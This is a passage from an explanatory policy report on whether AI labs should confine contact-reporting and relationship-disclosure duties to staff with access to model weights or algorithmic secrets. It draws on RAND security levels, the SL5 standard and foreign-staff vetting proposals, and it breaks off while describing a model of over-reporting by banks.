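# Limiting contact-reporting duties to AI staff with access to model weights or algorithmic secrets

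## What contact reporting is and what tying it to access means

Contact reporting is a security practice in which employees tell their employer's security team about certain contacts with people outside the organisation, which can range from one odd message to a marriage. Governments ask for these reports from officials who might interest a foreign intelligence service. AI developers have a similar worry, because a state that wants a lab's technology can try to break into the lab's computers or befriend somebody who works there. A lab that adopts contact reporting has to decide whether the duty applies to all staff or only to those with access to model weights or algorithmic secrets.

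In a hypothetical case, an unknown consultancy sends the same message over a professional network to two employees of one AI lab. It offers $300 for an hour's call about industry trends, on behalf of a client it doesn't name. One employee is a pretraining researcher, who works on the long first phase of training and knows techniques the lab has never published. The other is a recruiter who has never seen the training code and couldn't open the servers that hold the models, but knows who works on which team and who is thinking of leaving. Who must report the message?

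The offer closely resembles a real one described in *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which leads the US government's counterintelligence work. A South Korean consulting firm advertised for American semiconductor experts to advise unspecified clients for more than $300 an hour. The firm was a front for China's People's Liberation Army.

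The staff who handle such reports are usually called an insider-risk team. They assess what employees tell them and advise on what a person should have access to. Some labs have already hired the kind of people who would do this work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people with US intelligence backgrounds to look out for "internal risk" among its employees. Anthropic also warned, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

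### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The research organisation RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may themselves reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. The lab's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, though, which makes copying them easier to notice or block.

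Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier one, calls them "algorithmic insights". The term covers methods for training a model initially, improving it afterwards, and running it more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

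A stolen algorithmic secret can't be run like a stolen model, but it can improve the models a thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of improving a model with people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the method before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on, provided they had the computers and engineers to do so.

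For contact reporting, the more important difference between weights and algorithmic secrets is where they are kept. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Weights are terabytes of numbers that nobody can recite, so a spy who wants them has to find an employee who can copy them or help someone else reach them. Some algorithmic secrets, such as a training trick, can be explained in a short conversation, and to get one of those a spy may only need to find an employee who likes to talk about work.

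Labs limit the damage by restricting who knows what. Need to know is the rule that people get access only to what their current work requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A compartment applies that rule to a defined body of sensitive information or systems, which only people on an authorisation list can access. The pretraining researcher might be on the list for one family of training methods but not be allowed to read about another. "Sensitive access" means the ability to reach weights or algorithmic secrets, though deciding which jobs involve it is harder than defining it.

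An insider is anyone the organisation has trusted with access. NCSC reserves "insider threat" for a person who uses that position to harm the organisation, and adds that foreign adversaries can manipulate or coerce insiders into doing so. RAND notes that much insider risk comes from people who make mistakes and mean no harm. In the invented case, both employees are insiders and neither is an insider threat, but only the researcher has sensitive access.

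RAND's security levels, which come up often in this debate, rank a lab's defences by the attackers they could probably stop. For model weights, SL1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and SL2 a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, as well as an employee who turns against the lab. SL4 should stop a state-backed operation of about a hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million. SL5 should stop one of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, with around a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels for algorithmic secrets, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same five classes of attacker and add measures to those for weights. A lab can aim for different levels on the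 two scales; their example is a lab that seeks SL4 for its weights and stays at ISL2 for its secrets. Neither scale is a law, but other groups have adopted the vocabulary, as in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 standard for AI data centres. Higher levels place greater demands on staff.

### How an approach develops

According to RAND, espionage through people often begins with a search for individuals who have access and are vulnerable or influential in some way. Someone then contacts them, commonly with an attractive business or academic proposal, and lies about who they are. This contact can happen at professional conferences, in bars and clubs where the target group spends its evenings, or online.

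An approach from a foreign intelligence service can look like ordinary freelance work. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning about Chinese military intelligence. The version published by the Government of Canada, *Safeguarding our secrets*, describes officers and their affiliates who pose as staff of private consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms and advertise for analysts. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the fake recruiters then interview candidates and ask them to write reports on various topics. Next, they move the conversation to a platform they call more secure, and sometimes offer hundreds or thousands of dollars through a third-party payment service or in cryptocurrency. At some point in this process, they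 begin pressing the candidate for "non-public" information.

Much of the work in between is elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information through apparently ordinary conversation. NCSC notes that an adversary may also use it to learn what access a person has, or to judge whether they would make a good recruit. An adversary can therefore approach someone before knowing whether they can reach anything valuable, and the message to the lab's human resources recruiter might be an attempt to find out.

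Besides using money and flattery, an adversary can turn a favour into blackmail, according to RAND. The target agrees to something small, such as copying one file, after the adversary assures them it's no big deal. The adversary then says it was a very big deal and threatens to turn the target in unless they keep helping.

An intelligence officer may use a false identity even with someone they hope to recruit, so the target may never learn that a foreign state is involved. RAND observes that people without experience of this work imagine the spy must at some point pay, threaten or persuade an employee to betray the employer knowingly. That would be difficult, because many employees are loyal, and dangerous, because a report would expose the spy's own side. A false identity greatly reduces both problems, since the target may see no betrayal in helping, and any report would name a consultancy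 that can close overnight. The officer can also fit the story to the listener, posing as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the lab is too secretive, or describing a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast.

A rule to report "contacts with foreign intelligence" is close to useless, because employees won't know which contacts those are. *Protect Your Research* (2023), a booklet for researchers, says that an approach from foreign intelligence may at first look no different from normal business, networking or a request for academic collaboration. A workable rule has to name things an employee can see. NCSC's examples include a professional contact who wants information outside the scope of a contract, a request to leave official channels, and a casual acquaintance who knows a surprising amount about the employee's work. All of these can also have innocent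 explanations, so the rule will produce many reports of harmless contacts.

### What a report is for

In Australia, the Victorian Government's protocol for its officials calls reporting such attempts the first line of defence against potential espionage, because the warning lets someone act before harm is done. Reports also help ASIO, Australia's security service, advise the national government on the threat. Company staff usually start by reporting internally, as ASIO asks people with concerns to go to their own security manager first.

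Reporting also gives the employee access to advice. A security officer can tell the researcher to decline the call, keep the messages and say nothing about the team's work. Early reporting should also make it harder to blackmail an employee over a past favour, since the threat depends on the employer not knowing. An employee who has already told the insider-risk team about the copied file may be in trouble, but has much less to fear from a blackmailer.

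Contact reports also let a lab's insider-risk team link approaches that no single employee could connect. One offer of paid consulting looks like spam, but two identical offers to people in different departments look like someone working through a list. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* puts the number of adverts in the Chinese campaign in the thousands, so it is realistic to look for such patterns. The team can link only the offers that employees report, so if a researcher reports one and a recruiter at the lab deletes the other, the team has a single report and probably files it away.

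### Two duties under one name

"Contact reporting" covers two obligations that have little in common beyond the office that receives the paperwork.

A suspicious-contact duty requires employees to report only approaches that look like attempts to obtain secrets, access or influence. Employees would have to report the consulting offer with the unnamed client, for example, or an approach from a stranger at a conference dinner who already knows the name of an unannounced project and wants to keep talking over a private messaging app.

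A relationship-disclosure duty requires employees to report any tie that falls into a category their employer has set out in writing, whether or not anything seems wrong. The categories could include an engagement to a citizen of another country or a large personal loan from a foreign investor.

The main weakness of the suspicious-contact duty is that it depends on the employee noticing something. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seduction as a way to obtain algorithmic secrets, and note that foreign adversaries have sought long-term romantic or sexual relationships to maintain access to people with information. A partner of two years doesn't feel like a suspicious contact. A relationship-disclosure duty avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the employee is suspicious. But it requires the employer to collect facts about employees' relationships, families and finances,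 nearly all of them innocent, and the burden falls most heavily on employees with relatives abroad. Reporting a strange message, by comparison, takes a few minutes and usually reveals nothing about the recipient's private life.

Actual rules don't always separate suspicious-contact reporting from relationship disclosure. The *Foreign Contact Concern Report* of James Cook University in Australia covers contact with a foreign national that seems suspicious, persistent or unusual, or in which someone seeks information they don't need for their job. It also covers contact that "becomes ongoing", which can include a friendship in which nobody asks anything suspicious, so the rule requires some relationship disclosure too.

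Much of the disagreement about who should report comes from treating relationship disclosure and suspicious-contact reporting as one duty. That a lab has no business knowing whom its receptionist is dating is a reasonable objection to relationship disclosure, but not to asking the receptionist to forward a strange message. If someone replies that spies also approach receptionists, that is a good reason to have receptionists report suspicious contacts, but the lab still needs a separate reason to ask about dating.

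### The three arrangements

A lab has three main ways to assign the duties to report suspicious contacts and to disclose relationships. An access-only arrangement applies both duties only to staff who can reach model weights or algorithmic secrets. A whole-workforce arrangement applies both to every employee. A split duty requires everyone to report suspicious contacts, but only staff with sensitive access to disclose relationships.

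Under all three options, the pretraining researcher has to report the consulting offer, and disclose an engagement to a foreign citizen if that is on the list. The options differ only in what people like the recruiter have to do.

| Arrangement | The recruiter receives the consulting offer | The recruiter gets engaged to a foreign citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Access-only | May report it | Need not disclose it |
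| Whole-workforce | Must report it | Must disclose it |
| Split duty | Must report it | Need not disclose it |

The table says "may" because an access-only arrangement doesn't forbid the recruiter to report, and a sensible lab would welcome the report. But the recruiter has no duty to report, and probably doesn't get the training and reminders that tend to come with one. Supporters of the access-only arrangement can argue that it gives up less than it seems to, as long as people without a duty still speak up. Supporters of a wider duty doubt that a recruiter who has never heard of elicitation would notice anything in the message worth reporting.

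## What the proposals for high security levels ask of different staff

RAND proposes that, from SL2 upwards, labs give all employees, including recruiters, regular mandatory security training. The training covers social engineering (tricking people into handing over information or access) and includes guidelines for reporting suspicious activity. A lab would therefore teach receptionists and accountants to report odd messages well before it tried to keep out a foreign state. Most of the demands that apply only to people with access come at higher levels, and they involve repeated screening, monitoring, limits on travel and questions about private life.

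The two RAND reports and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* list measures for labs that want to withstand strong attackers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) starts from export-control law and proposes how closely a lab should vet foreign employees before giving them access to models. In the table, each RAND level also includes everything from the lower levels on the same scale.

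| Proposal | Everyone | Only people with access |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | Regular security training, with guidelines for reporting suspicious activity | Extra training for staff whose mistakes could expose the weights |
| RAND, SL3 | Background checks; training to recognise and report an approach | Extensive screening every six months; caps of 100, 50 and 20 people by type of access |
| RAND, SL4 | Insider-threat programme for anyone on internal systems; instructions for reporting illegitimate access | Stricter reliability programme for direct access to weights |
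| RAND, SL5 | No new personnel measure | Guards and counterintelligence support, which senior officials also get |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL2 | Protected channel for security concerns | Training about adversaries who want the lab's secrets |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL3 | No new personnel measure | Screening of new hires in relevant roles; compartment training; spot checks |
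| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL4 | Guidance on what to share in public | Relationship disclosure; travel approval; surveillance |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL5 | No new personnel measure | Clearance under one country's system; no remote work; possibly housing on site |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Background disclosure form; non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Foreign contact reporting from the third of five staff tiers; travel notification from the fourth |
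| Just Security | Checks of legal status and official lists | Review of foreign contacts for users of unreleased models; fuller vetting for people who could move weights |

### Reporting as a job for everyone

At SL3, RAND adds training to help employees recognize when someone is approaching them, which would cover the $300 consulting offer. The training is for employees, "not necessarily only those with access". That wording leaves unclear which employees need it, but an SL3 lab must still give all staff the SL2 training. RAND would also like the security team to stage attacks, such as sending the recruiter a fake consulting offer, and check whether employees report them.

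RAND supports the training with a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information from their employers. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. This is a good argument for teaching staff to speak up about colleagues, but weaker support for contact reports, because it doesn't show how often employees notice that an outsider is targeting them. RAND's term "suspicious activity" covers both situations.

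At RAND's SL4, every employee should know how and to whom to report suspected illegitimate access to the weights. RAND includes a route outside the company, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Otherwise, an employee might have to report to the person they suspect.

RAND's benchmarks don't quite create a duty to report suspicious contacts. RAND writes of "guidelines" and of training employees to report, but doesn't say that employees must report or set a penalty for not reporting. It specifies that reporting lost or stolen devices should be very easy and blameless, but doesn't say the same about reporting contacts. On the wording alone, the recruiter would get training and somewhere to send the message, but could still delete it. However, a lab that stages fake approaches to see who reports them clearly expects reports, and could make reporting suspicious contacts a duty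 by adding a sentence to the staff handbook.

### Closer scrutiny for people near the weights

An SL3 lab runs a background check on every employee. It also conducts extensive screening every six months of people with access to the weights or "any sensitive systems". RAND doesn't specify what the screening should cover, so it could include questions about foreign ties, but the benchmark doesn't require them.

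RAND also caps the number of people in the most exposed positions. At most 100 may run any code they choose on the weights, through a system that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on isolated computers in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. At most 20 may make copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

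The number of people with access matters because some technical limits apply to each person separately. RAND gives the example of a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output for each approved researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, but 100 researchers acting together could do it in ten months.

Together, these groups would include at most 170 people, and fewer if anyone belonged to more than one. If only they had to disclose relationships, most staff at a large lab would be unaffected. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set no such cap on how many people may know algorithmic secrets, and the pretraining researcher could know several valuable techniques without being one of the 170.

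At SL4, RAND splits the insider-threat programme into two tiers. The lower tier should match the US government's National Insider Threat Policy and covers anyone with access to internal resources such as the network or the codebase, which includes nearly everyone with a company laptop. The upper tier covers people with direct access to the weights. It is modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to decide who can be trusted around nuclear weapons. The lab would monitor these employees to some extent and, if possible, get help from counterintelligence agencies. A lab that copied the nuclear programme closely might also ask about personal relationships, but RAND doesn't list a duty to report them at any of its five security levels for weights.

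RAND also suggests that an SL4 lab occasionally test its employees' integrity. It concedes that the tests' predictive value is unclear, but recommends them because some forms have deterred misconduct.

At SL5, people who handle sensitive materials receive counterintelligence support and physical protection, such as security guards, to make it harder for anyone to threaten or extort them. Senior officials get the same protection even if they don't handle such materials, presumably because an extortionist can also exploit someone who gives orders.

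### Disclosing relationships

Relationship disclosure first appears by name at ISL4, where staff with access to "top sensitivity insights" must tell the insider-risk team about "all relationships that could present conflicts or coercion risks".

The duty applies to few people but is demanding. It covers domestic as well as foreign ties, since a domestic creditor or a spouse at a rival lab could also create a conflict of interest or a means of coercion. It also doesn't list the categories of relationship to report, so employees would have to judge which of theirs might be risky. This weakens the main advantage of relationship disclosure, which is that it doesn't depend on the employee's suspicions. A lab that adopted the measure would do better to define the categories itself.

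Other ISL4 measures use different wording for the staff they cover. Foreign travel is limited and needs advance approval for "staff with insight access", which seems to mean anyone who can reach algorithmic secrets. Surveillance covers staff who handle "critical" secrets. The lab combines records of their building entries, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of their communications, and a security team reviews anything out of the ordinary.

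Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't explain how "critical" differs from "top sensitivity". But from ISL3 upwards, a lab gives its secrets formal sensitivity labels, such as "restricted" and "highly restricted", and the duty to report relationships probably applies to staff who know secrets with the highest label. On that reading, a researcher who knows only secrets with lower labels would need approval to attend a conference abroad but wouldn't have to report a foreign fiancé.

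Disclosing a relationship looks fairly mild compared with some other measures on the ISL4 list. Guards may search employees' bags and clothing as they leave a secure workspace. People in high-privilege roles have to take holidays so that whoever stands in for them has a chance to notice misuse. A disclosure could even help an employee under this much observation by giving the insider-risk team an innocent explanation for a trip or a string of calls.

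ISL5 focuses more on preventing contacts than on reporting them. Only people within a single national clearance system, such as cleared US persons, can access specific secrets, and the lab doesn't routinely share them with foreign-national staff. Employees can't discuss the secrets outside approved areas, even in private conversation. They may also have to live on or beside the site, partly because this limits "unsupervised contact opportunities". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that measures at ISL4 and ISL5 would probably reshape how organisations work and some might be impossible without government help.

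The ISL paper calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It estimates what a lab would need to keep a given secret from a given class of attacker, and leaves the lab to decide whether the secret is worth the trouble. The benchmarks are a rough summary of expert judgement and published literature. RAND's earlier levels have much the same status. RAND warned that they aren't a standard, and that the experts it consulted didn't all support every recommendation. Only two of the 32 people it interviewed for the 2024 report were insider-threat experts. The ISL4 line on relationships comes with no example or data, so it's best treated as an informed opinion about what stopping a state-backed operation would take.

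### Why neither RAND report is access-only

Someone who read only the 2026 benchmarks could wrongly conclude that they apply only to staff with access to sensitive material. At ISL2, researchers with access to algorithmic secrets receive training about adversaries. At ISL3, people with access to compartments learn how to report suspected violations of the compartment's rules, such as passing a document to someone who isn't on the list. A stranger's consulting offer doesn't obviously count as a violation. The clearest ISL2 provision for staff in general is a channel for raising security concerns without fear of reprisal, which protects people who come forward but doesn't require anyone to do so.

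However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the general personnel measures in the 2024 report as given and repeat them only where protecting algorithmic secrets requires a change. A lab that wants ISL4 must therefore also reach a suitable security level for its weights, and every such level from SL2 up includes reporting guidelines for all staff. Even a lab at SL4 for weights and only ISL2 for secrets would teach every employee to report suspicious activity.

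Together, the two reports come closest to supporting a split duty, in which all staff report suspicious activity and only a small group discloses relationships. The fit isn't perfect, because RAND encourages general reporting without clearly requiring it, and the duty to disclose relationships appears in only one sentence, for one security level. A supporter of the access-only arrangement could accept all of RAND's training and still object to making reports compulsory for everyone. But RAND's reports don't support leaving the recruiter out of the training.

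### The SL5 Standard's five tiers of staff

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes closer to an access-only arrangement. It was written by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI labs, data-centre companies and government. The task force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

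Under the standard, a lab assigns every position to one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. The recruiter would presumably be at SenL-1. These levels are separate from SL1 to SL5, which rank a lab's defences, so a lab at SL5 would still have staff at SenL-1.

At SenL-1 and SenL-2, employees sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the lab monitors them. Foreign contact reporting begins at SenL-3, along with restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4, employees must also give notice of travel and acknowledge that some operations need two people to authorise them. SenL-5 adds special rules for custodians and restrictions that continue after employment ends.

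The standard contains little on the subject beyond the words "foreign contact reporting". It refers readers to a separate SenL Framework Document, from November 2025, for the full requirements of each tier. The standard does not specify whether the duty covers suspicious approaches, lasting ties with foreigners, or both. Under any of these readings, it does not require the recruiter to report the consulting offer.

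The pretraining researcher's tier is also unclear. The task force counts research that would help an adversary build comparable models among the assets to protect. But the standard's summary of the tiers bases a position's level on its access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", which are those the lab has decided need SL5 protection. A researcher could know a valuable training method without having much access to either.

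The task force doesn't necessarily want ordinary staff to ignore strange messages. This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. Teaching a recruiter to forward a message doesn't take years, so the document could easily leave it out. The document also supplements an existing US government catalogue of security controls, which describes awareness training for employees as part of an insider-threat programme, and the task force expects most controls from existing high-security baselines to apply as well.

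The standard also requires staff at all five tiers to fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that people complete for a US security clearance. The government's form covers relatives, foreign contacts and finances, among other things. If the private version covers them too, the recruiter would still have to disclose an engagement to a foreign citizen, either on joining or at the next screening, which at SenL-1 comes every 18 months. An employee at SenL-3 would presumably have to report the same kind of engagement soon after it happened. The lab would therefore learn much the same facts about both people, but it would learn them later for the recruiter.

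Custodians at SenL-5 are screened every 13 months, less than half as often as RAND recommends for people with sensitive access at SL3, a level meant to defend against much weaker attackers. With checks this far apart, the lab depends heavily on its monitoring and on employees' own reports to find out what has changed.

The SL5 Task Force doubts that a private company can vet people well enough to resist a top-priority state operation. Its later guidance, *Personnel Screening*, describes two routes for the highest tiers. A lab could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates its staff, or it could run the SenL system on its own. The task force considers the partnership the stronger option, but a partnership needs a willing government and may need new legislation.

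### Vetting foreign staff after the June 2026 order

In early June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the US defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies and help protect the most advanced models, according to Just Security. The possible kinds of help it listed included "assisting with personnel vetting".

A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the shutdown lasted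 nineteen days.

An order like this decides access by nationality alone, so a foreign researcher with years of good service loses it while an American who joined last week keeps it. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier floated a similar rule for all US labs, which would have denied foreign employees access to frontier models, until the industry objected.

An article in Just Security argues for sorting staff by access and conduct. US export rules already treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country of nationality. Defence contractors and chipmakers manage this with technology control plans, which set out who may access which technology, and under what conditions. Under a lab's plan, most employees would need only a check of their legal status and whether they appear on official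 lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, would have their "substantive contacts" reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. For the most sensitive roles, a lab could use a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, and weigh factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

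The term "substantive contacts" comes from US arms-export rules. It covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, ongoing business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests someone might pass technology on. A relationship-disclosure duty would cover much the same contacts, but under the Just Security proposal the employer asks about them. The proposal includes no standing duty for employees to report new contacts, so outside the roles with continuous vetting, a lab might not learn of one until the next review. It also doesn't address strange approaches to ordinary staff, and a lab could combine it with any of the three reporting arrangements.

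A lab at ISL5 would keep its most valuable secrets from foreign nationals, but Just Security warns that excluding them would push top researchers towards foreign competitors. It cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Limiting relationship disclosure to staff with sensitive access exempts recruiters, but given that share, many of the staff it still covers probably have close relatives or old friends abroad to report.

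State employment law complicates the vetting. Most leading labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that commissions an investigative report on a worker from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the worker request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with a job candidate. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access.

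The open questions in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* include how to monitor staff lawfully in California and Illinois and how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. Asking employees to report their own contacts avoids at least California's rules on outside investigators, because the lab doesn't commission a report from one. The lab may still have to comply with other privacy laws when it stores and uses the answers.

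## The case for covering only staff with sensitive access

Even if a lab can lawfully ask employees about their relationships, it has to decide whether to ask all of them. Supporters of an access-only arrangement would ask only people with sensitive access. Their argument has four premises:

1. The harm that can come through an employee rises with what that employee can reach.
2. A lab should intrude on someone's private life only to prevent a harm serious enough to justify it.
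3. People who choose sensitive work can accept its conditions knowingly.
4. Insider-risk teams have limited attention, and every report of a harmless contact uses some of it up.

If all this is right, the lab should ask the pretraining researcher about a foreign fiancé and leave the recruiter alone.

### Harm and access

A spy who wants model weights needs someone who can access them, so the link between access and harm is hard to dispute. The US government similarly grades its own positions by the damage their holders could do, as Just Security notes, and investigates people accordingly.

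The premise fits algorithmic secrets less well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that critical knowledge sits in the minds of researchers, executives and "a wide variety of other personnel". The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A recruiter hiring for a new team has to know roughly what the team does, and may hear at lunch which method it has just abandoned.

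There is good reason to base the access list on what people know as well as which systems they can open, and the list may then run well past the 170 people that RAND's caps allow near the weights. But a recruiter still knows only the outline of a project, while a researcher knows how to make it work, and compartments exist to preserve that difference. The case for covering only some staff fails at a lab where everyone knows all the secrets, but the lack of compartments there is a more serious problem than contact reporting.

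A spy can also use someone like the recruiter to find people with access. Supporters of the access-only arrangement can reply that the spy must still get the secret from someone with access, who does have to report contacts. But a lab with this arrangement accepts the risk that a recruiter's partner could quietly collect names for years.

### Asking about private life

When an employee reports a new partner or a loan from an uncle, the lab also learns about the partner or the uncle, neither of whom works there. The lab can justify asking these questions of someone who could copy the weights, because the potential harm is large enough. The questions are harder to justify for a recruiter, who could mostly leak a list of names, many of which are already on a professional networking site.

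A lab has to consider how much each question reduces the risk, because the size of the potential loss alone gives the lab no place to stop. If an enormous potential loss justified an awkward form on the tiny chance that the recruiter's fiancé matters, it would also justify questioning the researcher's siblings and reading everyone's private messages. Asking the recruiter probably reduces the risk a little, while thousands of people would certainly bear the intrusion.

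Staff with relatives abroad would bear most of the burden of contact reporting. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, in which 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. A lab's disclosure rule could leave staff feeling similarly profiled. Limiting the rule to staff with sensitive access wouldn't remove this problem, but it would affect fewer people, and the lab could give them a better reason for why they are covered.

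The lab also has to protect what it collects. A file of employees' debts, affairs and relatives abroad would help a foreign intelligence service find someone to pressure. Limiting the file to staff with sensitive access would expose fewer people, although it would still contain the entries a spy would most want. Covering more staff also adds legal and hiring costs and intrudes on more people's privacy.

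### Choosing sensitive work

If the disclosure duty applies only to the team that handles the weights, a researcher offered a place on that team can read the conditions first, turn down the role, and keep working at the lab. Researchers would have to leave the lab to avoid a duty that came with every job.

Staff may not be entirely free to refuse sensitive work, because the most interesting research is often the most sensitive and refusing could stall a career. A project may also become sensitive years after someone joined it. A lab can reduce these pressures by explaining the conditions of access early and letting people change teams without penalty.

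Consent makes the duty fairer to people with access, but it does little to show that everyone else should be exempt. An accountant who signs a contract with a disclosure clause has also knowingly agreed to it, and the researcher's fiancé hasn't agreed to anything, whichever staff the duty covers. The case for exempting other staff therefore has to rest on the remaining premises.

### Why AI staff would have so much to report

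AI labs employ many people from other countries, so a duty to disclose foreign contacts would produce more reports there than at a company whose employees all grew up nearby. It's hard to say exactly how international the labs are because they don't publish the figures.

Just Security cites an estimate that 70 per cent of researchers were born or educated abroad. The figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Voices of Innovation* combined three overlapping lists of the top 100 US-affiliated researchers, based on work published from 2010 to 2021. One list ranked them by number of papers, one by citations and one by a measure that combines the two. Of the 217 people on the lists, at least 152 had been born or had studied abroad. About 74 per cent of the 217 worked mainly at universities while publishing, and most were late in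 their careers or retired, so the estimate describes eminent professors better than the staff of an AI lab. It also counts Americans with a foreign degree.

Just Security gives two further figures that look unreliable. It reports that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had first degrees from China, and that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers work at US institutions. Both figures match "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* by MacroPolo, a think tank. But MacroPolo has closed, and its closing notice rules out any new work on its site. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), published before the closure, put the China-educated share at 47 per cent in 2022. The Economist later applied MacroPolo's method to papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. It found that half the researchers had begun their careers in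 China, and that 68 per cent of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed there, which leaves far too few for 72 per cent to be in the United States.

The evidence about people who work in America is better. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, the Paulson Institute found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Economist put the share at roughly 35 per cent in 2025, about the same as the share with American first degrees. It also looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That group is probably the closest to a whole lab's workforce.

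Researchers who come to the United States also tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. A lab might therefore ask the same employee about parents and old classmates for decades.

Researchers, including Americans, also gain foreign contacts through work. In CSET's group, 82 of the 217 people had co-written at least one paper with someone in China. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites a study by the company alphaXiv that found Americans and Chinese have collaborated on research more often than any other pair of nationalities since 2018. If a lab counts co-authors and regular correspondents as disclosable contacts, a sociable researcher could have ten to report, not counting family.

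### What 40,000 reports would involve

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 4,000 staff, 100 of whom have sensitive access, that each employee has ten disclosable contacts a year, and that a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each report. If everyone has to disclose, the insider-risk team receives 40,000 reports a year and spends 20,000 hours on them, full-time work for about eleven people. If only the 100 have to disclose, it receives 1,000 reports and spends 500 hours.

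The forty-fold difference depends heavily on how many people have access. If 1,000 employees know algorithmic secrets, the narrower duty produces 10,000 reports and takes 5,000 hours. Accountants and recruiters also probably have fewer than ten contacts a year. If staff without access average two, covering everyone produces 8,800 reports and takes 4,400 hours, still almost nine times as many as covering only the 100 people with access.

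The main difficulty is false alarms rather than the salaries of eleven reviewers, which a leading lab could afford. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless report in a hundred, universal disclosure leads them to suspect about 400 innocent relationships a year, compared with about ten under the narrower duty. Even if they correctly flag a real spy, they still have to pick that person out from the other 400.

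### How too many reports can hide the useful ones

Banking has a similar problem. US banks have to report transactions they find suspicious, and the government can fine them if they don't. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts mathematically modeled what happens when those fines get too large.

In the model, a transfer is either money laundering or legitimate. The bank can pay to monitor it, and then gets a high or low signal that is right more often than not. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but it doesn't fine banks for reporting innocent customers.

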